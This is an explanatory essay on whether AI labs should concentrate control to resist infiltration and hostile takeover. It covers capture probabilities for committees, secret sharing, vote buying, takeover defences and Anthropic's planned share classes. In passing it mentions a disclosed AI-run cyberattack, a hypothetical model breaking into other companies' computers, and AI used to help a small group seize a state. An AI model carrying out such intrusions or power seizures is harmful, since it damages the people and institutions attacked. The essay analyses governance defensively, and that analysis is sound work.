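# Centralising control of an AI lab against infiltration and takeover, and what it costs in accountability

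## The argument for concentrating power, and the argument against

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems. Most work in AI safety concerns the severe harm that such systems could do, but some people in the field also worry about the companies. A foreign intelligence service, a hostile investor, a rival or a government might infiltrate or take over one of these labs and use what it has built for purposes its founders would have rejected. One proposed remedy is to centralise control, which means allowing fewer people to make or block a decision, or to have access to what the decision concerns. The obvious worry is that nobody else can stop those few people if they go wrong.

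A lab's leaders might consider centralising control when their security staff suspect that a foreign state is trying to recruit two of the engineers and, in the same month, an investor with no interest in safety starts buying shares. Someone suggests giving the final say on everything important to five people who have known each other for ten years. This would be quick and would probably feel safe, but the leaders would still have to ask whether it was safe and who would find out if it wasn't.

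### What "control" covers

"The final word on everything" covers three kinds of power that work quite differently. Control can mean having enough votes in the company to pick the directors, and through them the chief executive. It can mean authority over particular decisions, such as whether to train a model, release it, or let an army use it. Or it can mean access, the practical ability to copy or alter a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or to read the lab's research secrets.

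A proposal to centralise control of an AI lab has to specify whether it means shareholder votes, access to the servers or authority over releases, because different people can hold each. A founder with most of the votes may have no server login. An engineer who runs the servers can copy the model weights without owning any shares, so giving the founders more votes does not stop a spy in that job. Locking up the weights, in turn, does not prevent a hostile bid for the company. Authority over releases can also sit outside the company. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the release of powerful models blocked or reversed if they fail high safety standards. An official with that power could veto releases without having any votes or server access.

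A company's board of directors hires the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approves the largest decisions. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on things like mergers, normally with one vote per share, though a company can give some shares far more votes than others. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public describes one such share, held for its co-founders, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the choice of most directors, whom a separate trust chooses. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters also name a public purpose. Delaware, where many American companies register, requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Directors therefore have room to turn down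 profit, but the public gains little power over them, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance.

Infiltration and hijacking are different threats. Infiltration means getting people, software or AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) inside an organisation while they serve someone else's ends. An engineer who does good work for two years while quietly sending design documents to a foreign ministry is an infiltrator. Hijacking means gaining the power to turn a lab against its stated purpose, by purchase, vote, law or coercion, and it can happen in the open. Elon Musk's 2025 bid for OpenAI was a public offer. The US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* explains that this label restricts military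 contractors from doing business with the company. Supporters of either move would reject the word "hijacking", so somebody has to decide what counts as an attack.

Accountability is a duty to explain one's decisions to people who can question those decisions and impose consequences. Suppose a chief executive releases a model before the testers have finished. She is accountable to the directors if they can ask her why and dismiss her when the answer is bad. Writing a frank blog post about the decision, when nobody can impose consequences, would make her transparent, which is weaker than being accountable.

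### The case for a small circle

Set out as premises, the argument for concentration goes roughly like this:

1. The lab's work matters enormously, perhaps to everyone alive.
2. Hostile outsiders are trying to enter the lab or seize it.
3. Wide participation gives them entrances, since everyone with a vote, a veto or a password is someone to bribe, threaten, deceive or replace.
4. A few trusted people are harder to capture than many.
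5. So the decisive power should go to a few trusted people.

The argument for concentrating power is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. Nobody can recall stolen weights, and a lab that waits for proof of an attack may get it too late.

Still, the four claims above do not support the conclusion without a fifth, that the protection the lab gains by concentrating power is worth more than what it loses. The claim about entrances is also stronger for access to secrets than for votes. One corrupt person with the right password can leak a secret, so each additional password holder adds some risk. An attacker who wants to win a vote has to capture a majority, so extra voters may well make the attack harder. People thinking about model weights and people thinking about board votes can therefore disagree about wide participation and both be right, because they are discussing different kinds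 of control.

There is also a moral argument for holding power, which doesn't depend on the threat of spies. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, made it in *Democracy is worth it* (2026). He argued that refusing power doesn't make anyone innocent, because somebody else will use it, and that good people should take as much as they can defend and repair their institutions as they go. His main example was the United States, including the colonisation of North America, and many replies debated whether anybody should defend that. His AI example, OpenAI, weakens the case. It began with ambitious bylaws, a promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival and assist it instead if it got close to the goal first, and a board that had thought at least somewhat hard about staying on course. As far as Habryka could tell, all of this failed almost as soon as it was tested. He concluded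 that OpenAI's directors should have done the job full-time, and that the members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the trustees without a financial stake who elect most of that company's directors, should do the same. One puzzled reader said the post sounded like a defence of Anthropic's whole strategy, which the reader had thought Habryka opposed.

### Replies to particular premises

The day before, Habryka (2026) had warned against the same ambition in *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*. In its story, a wise king unites the neighbouring lands, and each new province strengthens the kingdom against outsiders but not against insiders. Then a rival noble poisons the king and inherits the whole kingdom. The story challenges the claim that a few trusted people are harder to capture. Perhaps each of them is, but capturing them now wins everything, so an attacker will try much harder.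 One commenter called this a single point of failure, meaning one person or body whose capture, error or loss is enough to make the whole fail. Habryka does not rule out centralising, but he asks people who plan to concentrate power to think hard about whether they can defend it from corruption and adversaries. He does not accept "they are good people" as a plan.

Another commenter thought Habryka had the history backwards, because groups that coordinate well are harder to co-opt. The conquistadors played American peoples off against each other, and the Persian empire funded quarrels among the Greeks. Habryka conceded much of this. He answered that the worst arrangement is a loose movement that takes its direction from whoever has the most prestige, because it coordinates badly and is also easy to co-opt. He would feel better about the AI safety world if it had formal membership and something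 like courts. *Informal leadership structures and AI safety* supports this by arguing that when a community never formally grants its leaders any power, it has no way to take the power back.

Both sides of that exchange relied on fables and hand-picked examples of empires, which are weak evidence. Still, the exchange suggests that a group's size is a poor measure of how well it can defend itself. A committee with clear rules and a way to remove a member differs from a group of friends whom everybody happens to defer to, even if each has five people.

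A separate objection is that concentrating power removes correction from inside the lab. Another reader of Habryka's post argued that every leader fails in some way, so what matters most is whether leaders can hear what is going wrong and change course. The loyalty of a trusted few protects against bribery but does very little to prevent honest mistakes. Shutting out other employees does close some routes to attackers, as the argument for concentration holds, but it also excludes the people best placed to notice that something is wrong, including that one of the trusted few is under someone else's influence.

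Even if hostile outsiders exist, leaders have a conflict of interest in assessing the threat, because they gain power when they judge it serious. Much of their evidence will also be secret. *If EA community building could be net negative what follows*, a post about effective altruism (the charitable movement from which much of AI safety's early money and staff came), argues that leaders of social movements tend to overvalue measures that increase their own control, whether or not they notice themselves doing it. A commenter on Habryka's post added that no good leader thinks, at the time, that they are concentrating too much power, because each believes they are taking only what the greater good requires. If so, asking leaders to search their consciences will not help much. They may still be right about the threat, but one would want to see independent evidence.

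The most radical reply accepts the first premise, that the work matters enormously, but concludes from it that power should not be concentrated. *Resilience via fragmented power* argues that catastrophe is possible only because power is concentrated, and that even an AI system that faithfully serves its owner is dangerous for that reason. On this view, higher stakes make it worse for five people to have control, if only because a small group might use such systems to seize a state.

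### Where the dispute comes from

Much of this argument took place on a few internet forums before it reached boardrooms. In 2023 the pseudonymous writer trevor argued there that the AI safety community takes its own survival for granted. Its members had chosen an engineering problem at the centre of great-power politics, trevor wrote, but acted as though intelligence agencies and large technology companies would leave them alone. The post's main example was the "clown attack", which makes an idea look ridiculous by making ridiculous people its most visible supporters, so that ambitious people avoid it. In trevor's view, social media platforms could find such tricks by trial and error on billions of users, and governments could adopt them. trevor put the chance that clown attacks were common, and that governments used them deliberately, at more than 70 percent.

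The replies were mostly sceptical. One commenter wrote that basically nothing in the post was true. The commenter argued that people have always used low-status messengers to discredit ideas, that human minds, unlike software, do not have flaws that give an attacker total control, and that AI companies were too busy building AI to steer anyone's thoughts. In reply, trevor said the post was about the big technology platforms and the intelligence agencies, not labs like OpenAI. Another reader thought it quite likely that somebody had tried a clown attack on purpose, but saw no sign that the practice was widespread. This reader also pointed out that the press was taking AI risk more seriously, the opposite of what a successful campaign would produce.

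The sceptics are more convincing on the specifics. trevor conceded that the world would look much as it does now whether or not these techniques had won, so the present state of the world is no evidence either way. trevor responded by putting the burden of proof on anyone who thinks minds are safe. That is a risky way to support the premise about hostile outsiders, since a leader could use it to justify almost any emergency power. Still, a community can fail to plan for infiltration whether or not clown attacks exist. trevor recommended covering webcams, reading paper books and staying off news feeds, not handing power to a few people. If people were as easy to steer as trevor claims, five trusted leaders could be steered too.

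A year later, Richard Ngo (2024) argued from nearly the opposite direction in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. His examples included raising large sums, seeking influence in governments and companies, keeping research and model weights from the public, and favouring people already worried about AI when hiring and awarding grants. He thought the community did this more than most advocacy groups because it reasons from consequences, feels unusually pressed for time, and recruits from a narrow elite. He also argued that the world has strong defences against people who gather power, and that the reasons those people give do little to weaken them. He counted public criticism of labs that withhold their models and the rise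 of a movement for open-source AI among these defences.

Ngo's account adds a feedback loop to the case against concentration. Hostile outsiders are a given in the numbered argument, but he sees them as partly a response to attempts at control. People who think it is their job to *ensure* a good outcome try to control others, the attempt backfires, the backlash frightens them, and they seek more control. He recommended working on legitimacy instead, for example by informing the public or building mechanisms that stop power from concentrating. He also recommended caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than about whether they already worry about AI.

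Several readers objected that Ngo worked at OpenAI, a company seeking far more power than any advocacy group, and he then added a disclosure. Others doubted the comparison with advocacy groups, which Ngo had not tried to measure. Will Aldred suggested that the community could also get better at winning power struggles, which he admitted was uncooperative but thought worth pursuing to some degree. Lukas Gloor doubted that competence and concern about AI risk can be separated so neatly, since someone who still dismisses the risk probably lacks some important kind of competence. Ngo answered that people who take the risk seriously tend to lack other kinds, because a talent for abstract ideas rarely comes with a talent for fast-moving situations. If he is right, choosing the trusted few by how worried they are would tend to select people who handle fast-moving situations poorly.

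The harshest review of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* came later, from a reader who scored the post at zero without disputing its facts. The reviewer argued that American politics polarises any issue that becomes prominent enough, so a more cooperative approach would not have kept AI safety from becoming polarised. The reviewer may be right, but this objection weakens Ngo's advice more than his diagnosis, because people who gather power could still provoke more resistance than necessary.

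### Facts, values, and an uncomfortable chief executive

At least one of the people who would belong to the small circle says he doesn't like it. In a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast in November 2025, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" and a few people. Asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2026, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*). Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety, so the companies were largely policing themselves (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). In an essay two months later, Amodei went further and wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves" (quoted in Axios, 2026, *Behind the Curtain*).

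After Anthropic disclosed an AI-run cyberattack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused those sounding the alarm of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules bent to suit the companies that lobby for them. This is the same complaint about self-interested threat assessment, now directed at Amodei, who was asking for limits. Fortune (2025) had earlier reported his furious denial that he wants to control the industry. His later call for a law that would let officials block Anthropic's own releases is better evidence of sincerity than the discomfort he expressed in the interview, because such a law would be a substantial burden on the company. He also has doubts about legislation, warning in *The Adolescence of Technology* that government action can coerce people who are sceptical of the risks and might turn out to be right.

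The argument for concentrating power rests on both factual claims and value judgements. Whether hostile outsiders are trying to get into labs is a question of fact, even if much of the evidence is secret. Whether wide participation gives them ways in, and whether a small group is harder to capture than a large one, are also questions of fact. The answers will differ between votes, decisions and passwords, but cases and arithmetic can settle them. Calling a group "trusted" depends partly on its record of honesty, which is a fact, and partly on a judgement about whose trust should count. The claim that the work matters enormously combines a forecast about what AI will be able to do with a view about what is worth protecting.

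The unstated premise that protection is worth the loss of accountability is a value judgement. Two people could agree on every fact about infiltration and takeover and still disagree about this premise, because one of them thinks people affected by a decision are owed a say in it even if that makes the lab easier to attack. People could still object that no one elected Amodei even if Anthropic were perfectly secure.

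## How the number of decision-makers changes the chance of capture

Whether a few trusted people are harder to capture than many depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose that a committee of *n* people runs a lab, and that an attacker has probability *p* of capturing each member over the next five years. A member counts as captured if something such as a bribe or a threat makes them act for the attacker, or if they worked for the attacker from the start. Suppose also, for now, that capturing one member doesn't change the chance of capturing the others.

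The committee uses a threshold rule, meaning that an act needs the consent of at least *k* of the *n* members. An attacker who wants to push something through therefore has to capture *k* of them, and the chance of that is

$$P = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{j} (1-p)^{n-j}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly *j* members are compromised. The binomial coefficient counts the possible groups of *j* members, $p^j$ is the chance that everyone in one such group is compromised, and $(1-p)^{n-j}$ is the chance that no one else is.

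Suppose a committee has five members, a threshold of three and a *p* of 10%. There are ten possible groups of three, and the chance that all three members of a given group are captured while the other two are not is 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.081%. The chance that exactly three members are captured is therefore 0.81%, and including the cases where four or five are captured raises the total to 0.86%. A single leader with the same powers is safer only if the leader's own risk is below 0.86%, about a twelfth of an ordinary committee member's. Some people may be that hard to capture, but a lab would have trouble confirming that its leader was one of them.

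Under majority rule, the attacker's chance of capturing the committee is 2.8% with three members and 0.27% with seven, so larger committees are safer still, but only while *p* is below one half. If an attacker could capture each member with probability 60%, they would capture a majority of five 68% of the time, and the lab would be slightly safer with a single member in charge. Bribes probably don't work that often, but a convincing lie about what a rival lab is about to do might.

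### Seizing, blocking and leaking

Some attackers would be content to stop a lab from doing something, such as cutting off a customer or shutting down a model that is breaking into other companies' computers. If each of the five members has a veto, one captured member is enough, and the chance that at least one falls is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. More generally, an attacker who wants to block an act that needs *k* consents has to capture *n* − *k* + 1 members. For the committee of five, with *p* still at 10%, the two risks move in opposite directions:

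| Consents needed | Chance that an attacker can force an act | Chance that an attacker can block one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The best threshold for each decision depends on which failure would be worse. When a lab is deciding whether to release a powerful model, delay is usually the lesser harm, so it makes sense to require four of the five to consent. Delay is more harmful in an emergency shutdown, so a lab might let any two of the five order one and accept that two infiltrators could then shut down a system unnecessarily.

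Secrets are harder to protect, because one person with access can usually copy them without anybody's consent. The chance that at least one of *n* people leaks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is each person's chance of leaking. If *p* is 0.1%, the risk is 63% with 1,000 people and 4.9% with 50. This is why labs use need-to-know restrictions, which limit secrets or systems to staff whose work requires them. An attacker would presumably concentrate on the remaining 50, but the risk for each of them would have to rise about twentyfold, to 2%, before the lab lost the whole benefit.

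Involving fewer people helps against leaks and obstruction, while requiring more people to consent helps against seizure. A lab can do both by, for example, restricting the model weights to 50 employees and requiring three of five directors to agree before anyone changes the lab's purpose. Giving one person the final word on everything gives up the protection against seizure and adds none against leaks, because that comes from limiting access.

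A threshold rule can protect some secrets too. In *How to Share a Secret*, the cryptographer Adi Shamir (1979) showed how to split a secret number, such as an encryption key, into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them rebuild it while *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it. For a threshold of two, the method uses a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, and each person receives one point on the line. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the secret, but lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. For higher thresholds, Shamir used a random polynomial of degree *k* − 1. He did the arithmetic modulo a prime number so that every possible secret remains equally likely to someone holding too few pieces.

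If five people each held a full copy of the key, an attacker would have a 41% chance of getting it from at least one of them. Splitting the key so that three of them must cooperate cuts the chance to 0.86%. But this protection stops working while the key is in use, because anyone who controls the machine then can copy whatever the key unlocks. The engineers who run the models are still as attractive a target as before.

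### When members fall together

These figures assume that members are captured independently, which is often false. In correlated compromise, one cause, such as a shared employer, belief or threat, captures several decision-makers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one cause captures all five members together, and that otherwise the original odds apply. The attacker's chance of getting three votes is then 5% plus 95% of 0.86%, or about 5.8%, nearly seven times the earlier figure. Adding members exposed to the same cause barely helps, because the total cannot drop below 5%.

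Cryptocurrency owners often protect large sums with wallets that need several people's signatures. *Secure User-friendly Blockchain Modular Wallet Design Using Android & OP-TEE* (2025) reports that in February 2025 thieves got round such a wallet at the exchange Bybit through a supply-chain attack, in which attackers corrupt a product that their victims rely on. Requiring several signatures gives little protection when one compromised supplier can reach all the signers.

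This weakens the case for committees less than it might seem to, because a single leader from the same circle would usually be exposed to the same cause. A leader with that 5% risk, and the ordinary 10% risk otherwise, has a total risk of 14.5%, compared with the committee's 5.8%. Choosing members with less in common would lower the committee's risk. If the shared cause could reach only two of the five, the attacker would still need one of the other three, and the chance of seizure would drop to about 2.2%.

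How a lab picks its decision-makers therefore matters as much as how many it has. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1986) found that managers' quality varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised. Their model covers ability rather than loyalty, but five directors who owe their seats to one person may well share that person's blind spots. A group like Anthropic's seven co-founders, who share an employer and a history, is probably better than a group of strangers at noticing that one member has changed, but probably worse at resisting a mistaken idea that appeals to all seven.

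### An attacker who picks the target

So far, chance has determined which decision-makers are captured, but real attackers choose their targets. Game theorists have studied a version of this problem since 1921. They now call it the Colonel Blotto game, in which two sides divide limited resources among several contests and whichever side commits more to a contest wins it. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) surveys this work and recommends it to engineers who defend networks. The game's rule for winning a contest also gives a rough answer to whether one leader takes fewer resources to guard than a majority of decision-makers.

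Suppose an attacker has a budget *A*, and a member stays loyal if the lab spends at least as much on guarding them as the attacker spends on capturing them. Guarding a single leader then costs *A*. If a decision needs *k* votes from a committee of *n*, an attacker who can see how well each member is guarded will target the *k* who are cheapest to capture. The lab therefore has to spend *A*/*k* on every member, for a total of *nA*/*k*, which is 1.67*A* when three of five votes are needed. On these assumptions, a single leader costs less to guard than a committee, unless the committee must be unanimous, in which case the costs are equal.

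Those figures treat unguarded people as free to capture. In practice most people have some resistance of their own, from conscience or from fear of prison, so let it cost the attacker *r* to capture someone whom nobody is guarding. A leader now needs guarding worth *A* − *r*, and the committee needs *n*(*A*/*k* − *r*), or nothing if that number is negative. For any attacker rich enough to threaten a lone leader, the committee is cheaper when

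$$A < \frac{k(n-1)}{n-k}\, r$$

which for three of five means an attacker with less than six times the price of one ordinary member. Against a criminal gang, a committee may well be the cheaper thing to defend. A large state could easily have more than six times that price to spend, and then the lab saves money by guarding one person. The leader's character matters as well: if the leader is three times as hard to capture as a member, guarding the leader never costs more than guarding this committee.

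This argument for concentration has merit and applies to the attackers labs fear most, but it assumes that the lab can match the attacker's budget. A state that can outspend the lab will capture a lone leader. With a committee, the lab can at least make its defence harder to predict by randomising how it divides its resources among the members, which it can't do with one leader. Paarporn and Marden point out that an opponent can exploit any fixed allocation it can anticipate, so the best defence generally involves some randomness.

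The calculation also assumes that three people cost three times as much to capture as one. Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, showed that buying a group's votes can be far cheaper. In his example, a developer wants three neighbours to sell a shared green area for much less than it is worth to them, and needs two votes. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation if that vote turns out to be decisive. Each neighbour then does better by voting yes, whatever the other two do. All three vote yes, so no vote is decisive and the developer gets the land for almost nothing. A sole owner would have demanded the full compensation. The result holds for a committee of any size and any majority rule short of unanimity.

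That trick works only if the buyer can make each payment depend on how everyone votes. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) rules out such contracts and still finds committees surprisingly cheap to buy. In its example, three members would each suffer a private loss between 0 and 1 if a proposal passed, and the buyer wants to be certain of winning. Bribing two members costs 2, but bribing all three costs only slightly more than 8/9, because each member is then less likely to cast the deciding vote and has less reason to refuse the money. Being certain of a lone decision-maker with the same range of losses would cost 1, so the committee is slightly cheaper to buy. An earlier version of the paper, *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, links this to the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who apparently tried to convince jurors that he had already bought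 the jury.

Dal Bó also found that buying a committee stops being free when members suffer personally for voting the wrong way, whatever the committee decides, and when they can make binding deals among themselves. Accountability can create that personal risk if somebody can see each vote and punish a bad one. It then makes the committee harder to buy, although it is usually treated as something a lab gives up for security. However, open votes also let the buyer check that bribed members voted as agreed. Dal Bó concluded that secret voting is better when members care mostly about the outcome, and open voting when they care more about how others will judge their own vote.

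### Losing the leader

An attacker may also get what they want by removing people. In this model, a leader counts as captured if a government coerces them into signing orders, and as lost if they die or a government locks them up without access to a telephone. Shamir recognised this difference in 1979 when he wrote that keeping a key in one well-guarded place is the most secure arrangement but "highly unreliable", because a single misfortune, such as a sudden death or sabotage, can put the key out of reach for good.

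Suppose each person has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable. A lab with one leader then has a 5% chance of having nobody in charge, while a committee that needs three of its five members to act has only a 0.12% chance of being unable to act. But if the lab has no rule for replacing absent members, attackers have a reason to make members unavailable. If two are lost and the threshold stays at three, each of the three remaining members has a veto, and an attacker has a 27% chance of being able to block action. If the threshold drops to two, the chance of seizure rises from 0.86% to 2.8%.

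Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, choose a threshold by weighing the risk of theft against the risk of owners locking themselves out of their own funds. In their model, the best share of signatures to require is $\sqrt{1/a - 1/b}$, where *a* measures how fast a higher threshold reduces the owner's chance of reaching the money and *b* measures how fast it reduces the thief's. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 2.5, the best share is about 77%, or roughly four keys of five. Better security justifies a higher threshold because each extra signature then does more to stop a thief. The threshold should usually come down over time as owners lose keys, unless thieves are gaining access much faster. Ray and Saraswathi picked the model's curves to make the algebra easy, so a lab should rely more on the direction of these results than on the 77%.

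Shamir also described a compromise that keeps a strong leader but provides a backup. Signing requires three pieces of a key. A company's president holds three pieces and each executive holds one, so the president can sign alone and any three executives can sign without the president. If there are five executives and everyone has a 10% chance of being captured, adding the backup raises the chance that an attacker can sign from 10% to 10.8%. The company can then still sign if the president dies, but an attacker who captures the president can still sign alone.

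Losing people also damages communication. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, simulated networks of 10,000 nodes and measured the average number of steps between two nodes. In networks where a few hubs had most of the links, removing 5% of the nodes at random didn't change that average, but removing the best-connected 5% doubled it. In networks where every node had roughly the same number of links, it hardly mattered which nodes were removed. If a lab is anything like these networks, one that routes everything through five people could cope with ordinary resignations for years without learning how it would cope if those five were arrested.

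One advantage of a hub is that outsiders have fewer conversations to intercept. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, looked for the structure that best balances secrecy against coordination. Connecting five people through one central person takes four links, while connecting everyone to everyone takes ten. The central structure is better if outsiders are likely to detect any given link, and connecting everyone is better if detection is unlikely. But this result assumes that all members are equally likely to be exposed. When exposure depends on a member's position in the network, a reinforced ring, or a wheel whose outer members are also linked to one another, does better on average. The equal-exposure assumption fits an AI lab poorly, because its chief executive is a public figure.

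### Honest mistakes and unknown odds

Perfectly loyal people also approve bad proposals. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares hierarchies, where a proposal needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, where any one member can approve it. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) covers the cases in between with the same binomial formula as above, so the earlier table also applies to honest error. If each person wrongly approves 10% of bad proposals and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, a lone leader who can't be bribed still makes each mistake 10% of the time. A polyarchy of five approves 41% of the bad proposals, and a hierarchy of five rejects 41% of the good ones. A majority vote of five makes each mistake 0.86% of the time.

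Sah and Stiglitz found that majority rule is best when the two kinds of error are equally common and proposals are worth nothing on average. As bad proposals become more common or more harmful, the committee should require more consents. Suppose good and bad proposals are equally common, but approving a bad one does a hundred times as much harm as rejecting a good one. A five-member committee then has the lowest expected loss if it requires four consents. That loss is less than a sixth of the loss under majority rule and about a third of the loss under unanimity. For decisions that a lab cannot reverse, such as publishing model weights, the ratio may be higher than a hundred. These figures also assume that members err independently, but people who read the same reports tend to make the same mistakes.

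The larger gap in the model is *p*, because there is no good estimate of how often an intelligence service manages to turn a director or engineer at an AI company. The 10%, 5% and 0.1% used here are illustrations. For leaks, David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated the chance per person per year from three exposed scandals, including the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed. His estimates run from about four in a million to 2.5 in 10,000. In the leak formula, that range gives 1,000 people a yearly risk of 0.4% to 22%. Grimes meant his estimates as lower bounds, since he counted the staff of whole agencies as if they all knew the secret. The people who exposed those scandals were also whistleblowers, whom no foreign service was paying or threatening.

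The choice between a leader and a committee depends heavily on *p*, which is unknown. If *p* is 1%, the chance that three of five members are captured is about 0.001%, and a lone leader would have to be a thousand times as hard to capture as a member to be as safe as the committee. If *p* is 30%, the committee is captured 16% of the time, and a leader who is twice as hard to capture as a member is the better choice. The case for one well-guarded leader is therefore strongest where attackers find ordinary people easy to capture. *p* may also depend on the arrangement, because an attacker will spend more on a person whose capture gives them full control, as Habryka's story of the poisoned king suggests.

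## Takeover by investors or rivals, and founder voting control as a defence

An attacker who can buy enough voting shares doesn't need to bribe or threaten a lab's leaders. A majority of the votes is usually enough to replace the directors, who can then replace the chief executive. This kind of takeover is legal, and the shareholders who sell are often happy with the price.

### How hostile takeovers work

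A buyer normally starts with the directors, who can negotiate a merger and recommend it to the shareholders. If they refuse, the buyer can make a tender offer, which is a public offer to buy shareholders' shares at a stated price, usually well above the market price. A cheaper route is a proxy fight, in which someone with a small stake asks the other shareholders to vote for a rival list of directors. Activist investors, who specialise in such campaigns, mostly want higher profits or a sale of the company.

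For the largest AI labs, an activist investor is probably a more realistic threat than a buyer seeking a controlling stake. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* puts Anthropic's expected stock market value at $1.5 trillion, so half the company would cost at least $750 billion, which very few buyers could raise. An activist might need only a few percent of the shares and a persuasive complaint, such as that the lab has held back a profitable model for safety reasons. Private companies can usually restrict who buys their shares, but anyone can buy shares in a listed company, so founders tend to arrange their defences just before listing.

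One defence is a staggered board, which divides the directors into groups, usually three, and lets shareholders elect one group each year. On a board of seven, an attacker who wins every contest gains two or three seats at the first annual meeting and has to wait until the next for a majority. Delaware law also prevents shareholders from removing these directors mid-term without cause, unless the company's charter allows it.

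A poison pill makes it very expensive to build up a large stake without the directors' approval. The directors announce that if anyone passes a threshold, often 15%, every other shareholder may buy new shares at a steep discount. If an attacker holds 15 of a company's 100 shares and the owners of the other 85 buy one new share for each old one, the total rises to 185 and the attacker's stake shrinks to 8.1%. But directors can cancel a pill, so an attacker can start a proxy fight to install directors who will cancel it. Replacing a majority of a staggered board takes two annual meetings, so the two defences work well together. Neither helps once the directors change their minds. Twitter's board adopted a pill against Elon Musk in April 2022 and agreed to sell him the company ten days later.

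Super-voting shares, which give their holders far more voting power than their ownership stake would, are a stronger defence. If founders own 10% of the shares, and each of theirs carries ten votes while every other share carries one, they hold 52.6% of the votes and could outvote an attacker who bought all the other shares. Companies with more than one class of voting share are called dual-class companies.

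### Musk's offer for OpenAI

On 10 February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI, which was part of the group. Altman publicly refused the same day. Four days later OpenAI's directors unanimously rejected the offer, and their chair, Bret Taylor, said OpenAI was not for sale.

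A nonprofit has no shareholders, so the bidders could not bypass OpenAI's directors by making a tender offer or contesting an annual vote. OpenAI was planning to change that by converting its business into a more conventional company and compensating the nonprofit. The bid complicated the plan because it suggested a minimum price for what the nonprofit would give up. Musk's lawyers told a court that he would withdraw the bid if the board halted the conversion and preserved the charity's mission, so he may have wanted to obstruct the plan at least as much as to own the lab.

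Days after the rejection, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit's board special voting rights, so that it could overrule large investors after the conversion and resist another bid. When OpenAI completed its restructuring that October, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint every director, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026).

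Musk's bid for OpenAI supports the claim that hostile outsiders try to seize labs, if one counts Musk as hostile. He said he wanted to return OpenAI to openness and safety. Directors who can refuse every buyer can also refuse a sincere one, and voting rules don't help them judge whether a buyer is sincere.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes until the company prepared to go public. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Amodei's stake at only about 2%. The supervoting shares were meant to help protect him and his co-founders from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that by late September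 Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve a plan that resembled founder control at the software company Palantir.

The details come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus that the company filed on 26 October. It warns that its terms may change before any shares are sold. Anthropic will have five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
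|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together at most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | The Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders, which holds a single share | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also holds a single share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
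| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" only | No |

The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues. The seven members of the Founder LLC decide by majority how to vote it, so any four of them control the outcome (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

Each of Anthropic's founders holds about 240 million Class A shares, or between 1% and 2% of the company, and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote. In a conventional dual-class company, founders who sell or donate their super-voting shares usually lose those votes, which gives them a reason to keep their equity.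 Anthropic's arrangement removes that reason.

The share structure also limits the influence of Google, which competes with Anthropic and owns part of it. Google's Class N shares carry no ordinary votes. If Google sold them to an unaffiliated buyer, they would generally become Class A shares, but Class A shareholders can't outvote the founders either.

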